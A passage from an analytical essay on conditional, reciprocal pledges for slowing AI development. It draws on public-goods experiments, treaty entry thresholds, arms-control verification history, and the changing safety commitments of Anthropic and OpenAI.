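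In some groups, members simply chose whether to contribute. In the rest, each member named a number from 0 to 5 and agreed to contribute if at least that many other members did. Naming 5 meant refusing, because there were only four other members. A computer then selected the largest set of contributors whose conditions were all met. For example, if three members named 2, one named 4 and one named 5, the three who named 2 contributed and the other two kept their points.

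In the last ten rounds, members contributed 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% of the time without them. Contributions rose over time in the groups with conditional offers and fell in the groups without them. In another version, each member had a 20% chance of being someone who got nothing from the project, and nobody knew who those members were. The members who did benefit contributed 81% of the time with conditional offers and 53% of the time without them, although cooperation under conditional offers dropped sharply at the very end.

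In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) attribute the advantage to offers that carry no risk. For instance, a member who names 4 contributes only if everybody else does. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people stick to such offers and keep adjusting them to do at least as well as before, the group can settle only on outcomes where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

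In this game, such an outcome has four or five contributors. With four, each contributor gets 24 and the member who holds out gets 34. If each of the four has made its offer conditional on the other three, none of them gains by leaving, because the project would collapse and everyone would get 10. So where members can gain by free riding, a threshold below full membership allows a member to do so.

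These results have limited implications for AI because the computer carried out every offer, so nobody could sign and then cheat. The advantage of conditional offers also seems to depend on what people know about each other. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), people could offer any amount on condition that the group's total reached a given level. With full information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient and contributions were higher than under ordinary voluntary giving, but with incomplete information, voluntary giving did equally well. AI developers are probably closer to having incomplete information, since they can only guess how much their rivals fear a catastrophe.

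Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) ran the experiment in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* both with and without enforcement. Groups of four people with unequal resources negotiated for three minutes and then decided how much to invest in a shared project. The table gives the average investment as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group.

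| What the group negotiated | Promises enforced | Promises not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's own contribution | 45% | 34% |
| A list with a separate amount for each member | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone, set by the lowest proposal | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum works as an "I will if you will" offer, because a member who proposes more raises everyone's contribution and never has to commit to more than the others. Lists did badly because any member could veto them, and only 43% of negotiations over lists ended in agreement. When all four members had the same resources and benefits, lists did as well as the common minimum.

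AI developers are unequal, which favors a single rule, such as one ceiling on the size of training runs, over quotas tailored to each company. But a common minimum can be no stricter than the least willing participant will accept. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that including every country would therefore prevent any ambitious climate agreement, and suggest starting with a few of the largest.

Even without enforcement, people kept to the common minimum often enough that this design beat the other two with enforcement. Enforcement also helped it the most, adding 31 percentage points. However, the participants were playing for only about €20.

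### Punishing those who sign and cheat

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers who can sign a safety pledge and then break it. Each developer either takes precautions or skips them. In the main example, skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has won. Developers tend to copy strategies that have done well.

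The type of game depends on the risk of disaster. If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the payoffs imply the following:

- **Below about 33%**, both developers do better if both skip precautions.
- **From 33% to 67%**, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.
- **From 67% to 78%**, it is a stag hunt in which skipping precautions is risk dominant.
- **Above 78%**, it is a stag hunt in which taking precautions is risk dominant.

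Han and colleagues treat the range from 33% to 78% as one zone, where developers left to themselves mostly skip precautions even though they would do better if everyone took them. Assurance alone could work only in the upper part of that zone.

In the model, a pledge takes effect only if both developers sign. Honest racers never sign, while cheats sign and race anyway. A punisher signs, takes precautions if the other developer has also signed, races if it hasn't, and slows down a partner that cheats. When punishment is effective, punishers dominate the lower part of the conflict zone. At higher risks, developers that take precautions without signing are the most common. Honest racers prevail where the risk is low.

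The result depends on how much punishment slows each side. In one case, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat loses the race. In another, it cuts both speeds by 1, which stops the punisher while the cheat still moves at 0.5, and some cheats survive. An outside institution that punishes broken pledges gets similar results without slowing any compliant developer.

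Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied an earlier version of the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They found that the race was no safer when a developer started out safe and then copied its rival's last move, and concluded that making it safer would also require sanctions or rewards.

Han and colleagues see an advantage in voluntary pledges because developers who race without signing go unpunished, whereas penalties for all risk-taking would also suppress useful innovation. That makes sense in their model, where a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a catastrophe would harm everyone, developers who race without signing endanger those who signed, and few people would call a 30% risk low. The finding about punishment applies more widely, because a sanction that hurts compliant developers as much as the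 cheat is a poor deterrent in any race.

### How high should the threshold be?

Treaties also need a rule for when they take effect. According to the United Nations treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, had to be ratified by at least 55 countries. These had to include industrialised countries that together were responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An industrialised country could therefore ratify knowing that it would not have to cut emissions unless countries with most of the group's emissions had joined too.

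The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. After President George W. Bush withdrew support in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17% of the relevant emissions (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*). Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 the European Union backed its entry and dropped a demand that Russia raise its domestic energy prices to world levels (AFP, *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge*, 2004). President Vladimir Putin said that the EU "has met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification (DW, *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*). The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

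The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is stricter. It takes effect only after all 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratify it, according to ThePrint. In September 2026 it had 179 parties but was still not in force because it lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither.

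Russia, the ninth, ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted that the states whose ratifications were missing had made no progress for many years.

A demanding threshold reassures each member that it won't be bound while an important rival is not, but it also gives every required member a veto. If each of 44 states were independently 90% likely to ratify, the chance that all 44 would is about 1%. The chance that at least 35 (the number that have ratified the test ban) would is about 99%. A lower threshold is far easier to reach, but the states that stay out may be the ones the others fear most.

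Kyoto's use of emission shares is a compromise between the two. The protocol didn't require any particular country to ratify, and it could take effect without the largest industrialised emitter. AI developers could do something similar by requiring signatures from companies that together hold, say, 90% of the computing power used to train frontier models. A small company could then refuse without blocking the pledge, though a company with more than 10% would still have a veto and could bargain with it, as Russia did.

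### What a pledge has to spell out

Besides setting how many must join, a conditional pledge must specify who counts toward that number, what triggers the pledge, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, how others can check compliance, and what ends the restraint. Two proposals for AI differ on these terms.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a scheme that combines a capability trigger with a reciprocal response. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once developers have understood the problem and put safeguards in place.

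Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, based respectively on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and the law. They consider the shared auditor especially promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge for individual employees, rather than companies, to sign. Signatories would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier company sign. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves K and N open.

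| Term | Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | Researchers' walkout |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Developers that have a contract with the auditor | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| Trigger | A model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities | N employees of each company have signed |
| Who judges | The auditor | The website's operators, who verify each signatory's employer |
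| How others check | The auditor has access to the models | Public tallies before the trigger and published names after it |
| What ends it | The auditor finds that the model meets a safety threshold | K months have passed |

GovAI's scheme makes it easier for a developer to be honest about dangerous capabilities, because the developer loses much less ground if its rivals stop too. A developer that had to stop alone would have a reason not to look for such capabilities. In the version that relies on public pressure, rivals haven't promised to stop, so a developer that reports a danger may still pause alone. Under a contract, a developer could pay the fine and carry on. Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign a binding contract, and noted that antitrust law might forbid one.

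They also left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and which other models count as similar to it. If the pause covers only very similar models, a competitor with a somewhat weaker model can keep working and catch up. If several auditors use different tests, a company that has fallen behind might even try to trigger a pause so that it can catch up.

Vague triggers also make cooperation harder. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment on how groups respond when they don't know exactly where a danger begins. Together with earlier results, the experiment suggests that groups may cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold only if the uncertainty about it is no more than 10–30% of its value. Probably no one could locate a dangerous AI capability that precisely.

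The walkout has a much clearer trigger, because anyone can count signatures. But signing carries a risk that it didn't in the example with two companies. A signatory could lose their job if their name leaked before the pledge took effect, and people on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. In the two-company example, signing gained 5 if the pledge took effect. If the chance of that is only 2%, the expected gain is 0.1, and even a small risk of exposure outweighs it.

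The proposal would keep signatories' names secret until the trigger and publish only tallies that don't identify the companies. The author admits to having no real way to confirm where someone works without any risk of alerting the employer. Publishing the names afterwards would put some pressure on signatories to keep their word, but nobody outside a company could easily tell whether someone who still came to work was doing only safety research.

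It is also uncertain how much a walkout would slow development. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not be able to have a major impact for much longer. The same commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would not work without staff from xAI.

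That is a reason to require signatures from every company, but doing so gives each company's staff a veto. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, there would be a 21% chance that all seven would reach it. Without Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff may face greater government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, the chance would rise to 33%. The author asks whether this version would still be worthwhile, since American researchers would have to stop work while two Chinese competitors continued.

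## What does arms control show about trust, inspection and reciprocal restraint?

A party to a conditional pledge still has to judge whether its partner signed in good faith. Rival states have faced the same problem with weapons for over a century. Their record shows what can persuade a suspicious government that a rival is sincere, and why governments so often refuse to admit inspectors.

### How a concession can build trust

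A government can't see whether its rival only wants to be safe or would exploit any weakness. In game theory terms, a security-seeking state has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and an exploiter has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both would claim to be peaceful, so their statements don't reveal which type they are. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that risky concessions can distinguish the two. Either type loses if its rival takes advantage of a concession, but an exploiter also gives up a chance to take advantage of the rival, so it is less willing to make one.

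*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model as a two-round game in which each state is either a security seeker or an exploiter. In the second round, both types get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if they cooperate alone. A security seeker gets 2 from joint cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while an exploiter gets 1 from joint cooperation and 2 from exploiting a cooperator. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the size of the opening concession.

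A security seeker will cooperate in the second round only if it puts the chance that the other side is also a security seeker at one half or more. Suppose each side starts with an estimate of 1/3. Without further evidence, neither would cooperate. But if only security seekers make the opening concession, seeing the other side make it raises the estimate to 1.

A security seeker will risk the concession if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t), which is 2 in this case. An exploiter would lose too much by posing as a security seeker if α is at least 2t, which is 2/3. A concession between two-thirds of the later stakes and twice those stakes therefore separates the two types.

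In Kydd's model, a suitable concession exists however low initial trust is, but the range of sizes that work narrows quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.1 it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes that precisely. However, a concession doesn't have to separate the types perfectly. If security seekers made it 80% of the time and exploiters 20%, it would still raise the estimated probability that the other side is a security seeker from 1/3 to 2/3, which is above the threshold.

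Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most in the second round when the opening stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But when participants started with only a one-third chance of facing a security seeker, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports a similar difficulty in survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the Americans who least needed reassurance. Concessions seem to build trust as Kydd describes, but they seem to work least well where distrust is greatest.

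### Four attempts at restraint

| Agreement | Terms | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stop testing while they negotiate a ban | Each side's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No developing, producing or stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections, only consultation and complaints to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons program |
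| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, and on-site inspections for 13 years | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, but Russia later built a banned missile and the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Bush and Gorbachev's cuts, autumn 1991 | Parallel withdrawals of most short-range nuclear weapons | Almost none | Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but outsiders could not confirm all of Russia's cuts |

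The nuclear test moratorium began with a concession that required little of the Soviet Union. It announced its halt at the end of March 1958, when it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one. According to the National Security Archive (2003), President Eisenhower offered in August to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and both countries and Britain then held more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October. By Kydd's reasoning, the Soviet halt was weak evidence of good intentions, because a state that meant to exploit the others could have announced it just as easily.

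The negotiators never agreed on how to verify a permanent nuclear test ban. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but inspectors would still have to visit some sites to tell a test from an earthquake. American officials usually discussed 20 visits a year and later lowered this to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and for a time none. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He therefore had a reason to keep them out whether or not he planned to cheat.

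When the Soviet Union resumed testing, everyone knew at once, because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. But the United States had missed the preparations. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. By then the Soviet Union had set off a 50-megaton bomb, according to ADST (2016), an association that collects diplomats' recollections. An agreement to pause AI could fail in the same way if inspectors watched only for forbidden training and missed the preparations for it.

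Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing once it had given notice. Neither side was therefore under a firm commitment by 1961, and the Soviet resumption of testing that year was not simply a broken promise. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds that doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test and the wish to win over public opinion troubled the talks throughout. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside each other's territory, but did not ban underground tests.

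The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took custody of the treaty, and soon after signing it expanded a secret biological weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

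The Soviet biological weapons program looks like plain exploitation, but mistrust could also explain it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed this and thought the American program had merely become more secret. If Soviet leaders believed the same, some of them may have been stag-hunt players who lacked assurance. Nixon's concession was real, but it couldn't reassure rivals who couldn't verify it.

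The INF Treaty combined a large Soviet concession with inspection. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so Mikhail Gorbachev gave up a numerical advantage that a leader planning to exploit the other side would have wanted to keep. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have left Europe if Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had not come to trust each other. Trust was probably necessary for them to sign, but both sides still wanted inspectors in each other's missile factories.

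The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it left the treaty five years later. Prompt detection is of little use when a government takes years to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers such delays typical. It argues that hostile states won't limit weapons that matter to their goals, and that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF record supports the second claim better than the first, since the Soviet Union did destroy missiles it had valued.

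In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union pledged nuclear cuts without a treaty. A failed coup in August had left the Soviet Union close to collapse, and the American government worried about who would control Soviet warheads. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October.

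Neither side needed much trust to go first. These weapons had lost most of their military value by then, so a state that gave them up alone would have lost little (P − S was small in the formula for the trust threshold). Gorbachev had also been making concessions for years, including a cut of 500,000 soldiers that he announced in December 1988 without asking for anything in return. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all of its promises. The example is encouraging for cases where a state would lose little if the other side cheated, but it is a poor guide to a race in which being left behind could be disastrous.

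### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals may refuse the inspections needed to catch cheating because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check. Inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how few weapons a country really has, or how to overthrow its government.

In one model of arms control, a state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. An agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter the first state from arming, but that doesn't reveal so much that the second would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race. Suppose deterrence requires access to half of a country's military sites, but access to more than 30% would make an attack tempting. No level of inspection then satisfies both states, even if both would prefer to stop arming.

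The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even over a weapon that a cheating state could build quickly and use decisively. The monitoring state would see a breach at once and could respond just as effectively as it would have without an agreement. Until a breach occurred, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

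Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

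Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor the limits. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how weak its defences were, and that discovery would have made its guarantee to protect France worthless.

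The same trade-off explains the design of the INF inspections. American negotiators first demanded access to any missile site at any time, but settled for a narrower arrangement when they realised they couldn't accept such visits themselves. At a Soviet factory that made permitted missiles, a sensor at the exit could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that it couldn't hide enough to matter.

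Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This suggests the problem is common, but doesn't show that it caused every failure. They note that other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, but reply that hawks can block agreements only because the other side won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks.

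Their argument also makes the record of signed treaties less reassuring. If governments sign mostly where cheating is easy to see or brings little benefit, they will usually comply, and their compliance reveals little about the agreements they turned down. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in general in 1996. McDonnell reduces the problem by also studying failures, such as Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks.

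The record of violations is also incomplete, because nobody knows how many had no insider to reveal them. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological program, and much of what Iraq had hidden was discovered only when Saddam's son-in-law fled after a family quarrel.

### What carries over to AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking the chips used for large-scale AI development would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already solved. The preparation would include ways to inspect hardware without revealing secrets, and a partial system that states could expand quickly once they had the political will. The comparison is reasonable because advanced chips, like the material for nuclear weapons, come from a few large and expensive plants.

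Gan points to two other similarities. Rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake, and a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of exposing secrets. In Gan's model, an agreement can't start if monitoring takes twice the resources assumed, so a moderate security risk could be enough to prevent one.

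According to McDonnell, nuclear rivals cooperated more readily when neither expected to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders thought in decades, and when cheating was hard to conceal. These conditions are less favorable for AI, which many people in government and industry see as a contest for relative advantage that the next few years will decide.

Civilian use is a further obstacle to verification. After the First World War, the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Civilian and military AI are similarly hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic alternative for the interwar years, a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to monitor but ruinous for the economy. Plan A's temporary halt to training would also make monitoring easier at an economic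 cost, but on a smaller scale.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms with no security role own the sites. Many data centers fit that description, but some of their owners also serve the military. Inspectors could also learn a company's research secrets, so the exit sensor at the missile factory is a better model for AI than unrestricted visits.

AI also changes much faster than missiles did. A rule based on counting silos stayed meaningful for years, but a fixed limit on training runs would not. Baker therefore stressed quick detection and rules that the parties can update.

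Nuclear arms control differs most from AI development in what a successful cheat could gain. In 1987 each superpower had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first few weapons change the balance most. A ban on superintelligence resembles the limit of zero. By their reasoning, the chance of gaining a decisive advantage by cheating doesn't rule out an agreement, but the agreement would need almost perfect monitoring, which is likely to conflict most with security.

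A decisive lead would also leave less time to build trust. Reassurance depends on the first round having lower stakes than later ones, and Gorbachev needed several years of concessions to change American minds. If AI developers came within months of a decisive advantage, any concession large enough to notice might already be too dangerous to make. Governments that want to reassure each other through concessions would have to start while they could still survive a mistake.

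## What have AI companies promised, and on what conditions?

Since 2023, AI companies have published promises about when they would hold back a dangerous model. The first promises depended only on what a company's own models could do. Later ones mention rivals, at first as a reason to relax precautions and more recently as a condition for slowing down together.

### Promises about a company's own models

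Anthropic made the first promise of this kind in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required Anthropic to bring in the next level if a model passed a stated capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The company's own wording was less direct. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as writing that, in that case, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

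The policy bound only Anthropic, which also ran the tests and judged the results. The trigger did not depend on what rivals did. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026), a personal defence of the company's later changes, notes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

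Karnofsky had made the general case for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on precautions that take effect only when a danger appears. A company that thinks the danger is far off gives up little by making such a promise. That makes the promise easy to obtain but weak as reassurance, since by Kydd's reasoning a concession that requires no sacrifice doesn't distinguish sincere parties from insincere ones.

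At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds, and no one could penalise them for breaking their word. None made its promise conditional on what the others did, so the first company unable to keep risks below its thresholds would have had to stop even if the others continued.

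### What the first policy changed

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with some real changes while explaining why the company later rewrote it. To meet the third safety level, the company built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it activated that level in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

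The triggers worked less well, because Anthropic's models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty weakened its case for action by others. The climate experiments also suggested that vague thresholds make joint restraint harder.

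The policy also changed as the models improved. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and roughly halved how often it had to do a full assessment. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had good reasons for some of these changes; frequent assessments, for example, had left teams less time for thorough ones. But a rival relying on the policy would have had to trust Anthropic's judgment about which parts to keep.

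### Permission to relax if a rival does

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

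The version of April 2025 added a clause about competitors. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet these conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
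- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That is plausible. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40%. Anyone determined to do harm would use the rival's model, so keeping OpenAI's safeguards at 95% would prevent little.

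In the same example, the clause would let OpenAI lower its figure a long way before the overall risk rose much, and any figure above 40% would still be more protective than the rival's. A third company with a similar clause could then follow. The conditions would slow a race to the bottom and make it visible, but they wouldn't stop it. The clause also doesn't oblige OpenAI to be more careful when its rivals are.

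Critics had wider complaints. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Its concerns included the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against a model acting on harmful aims of its own. It also noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had stopped tracking a model's power to persuade. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, an argument Mowshowitz found "entirely unpersuasive". Removing a category from the policy lets a company drop its commitments in that area without using an exit clause.

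OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". When OpenAI later published a separate document on its legal obligations, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

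Anthropic also cited a political climate that had turned against regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. One example was security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it changed the policy before its models reached those levels.

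The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations in which its conduct will depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
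| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise applies when Anthropic would lose little by waiting, and the second is a reciprocal pledge. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", a point it clarified in April 2026. These are the choices of a player in a stag hunt. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to cooperate even if others did not, though it warned that it might revise the policy.

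Both promises to delay take effect only when a model is "highly capable". Under Anthropic's definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

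In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the actual pace of progress. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it equally, the threshold would not be met. Two months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic's promises about competitors would already apply. OpenAI's corresponding test for a Critical level of self-improvement is about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. A threefold acceleration could therefore bring Anthropic's promises into effect without halting OpenAI.

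The reciprocal promise also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of supplying that evidence, the chance of all four supplying it would be about 41%. Anthropic would assess the evidence itself, and it admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies.

Others have more say over Anthropic's own conduct than over how it assesses its rivals. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine any report that covers highly capable models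 and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons.

PC Gamer and others said Anthropic had abandoned the promise that distinguished it from its competitors. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset, and replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. That is true, but it doesn't help Anthropic's case much, because it means rivals never had good reason to count on the promise. The revision made the policy a more accurate guide to what the company would do, but it also removed the only published term that would have required Anthropic to stop before its rivals and accept the disadvantage.

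### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). It said Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was the clearest reciprocal offer any leading company had made, but "expect" is weaker than "promise", and nobody had agreed on how to verify a slowdown.

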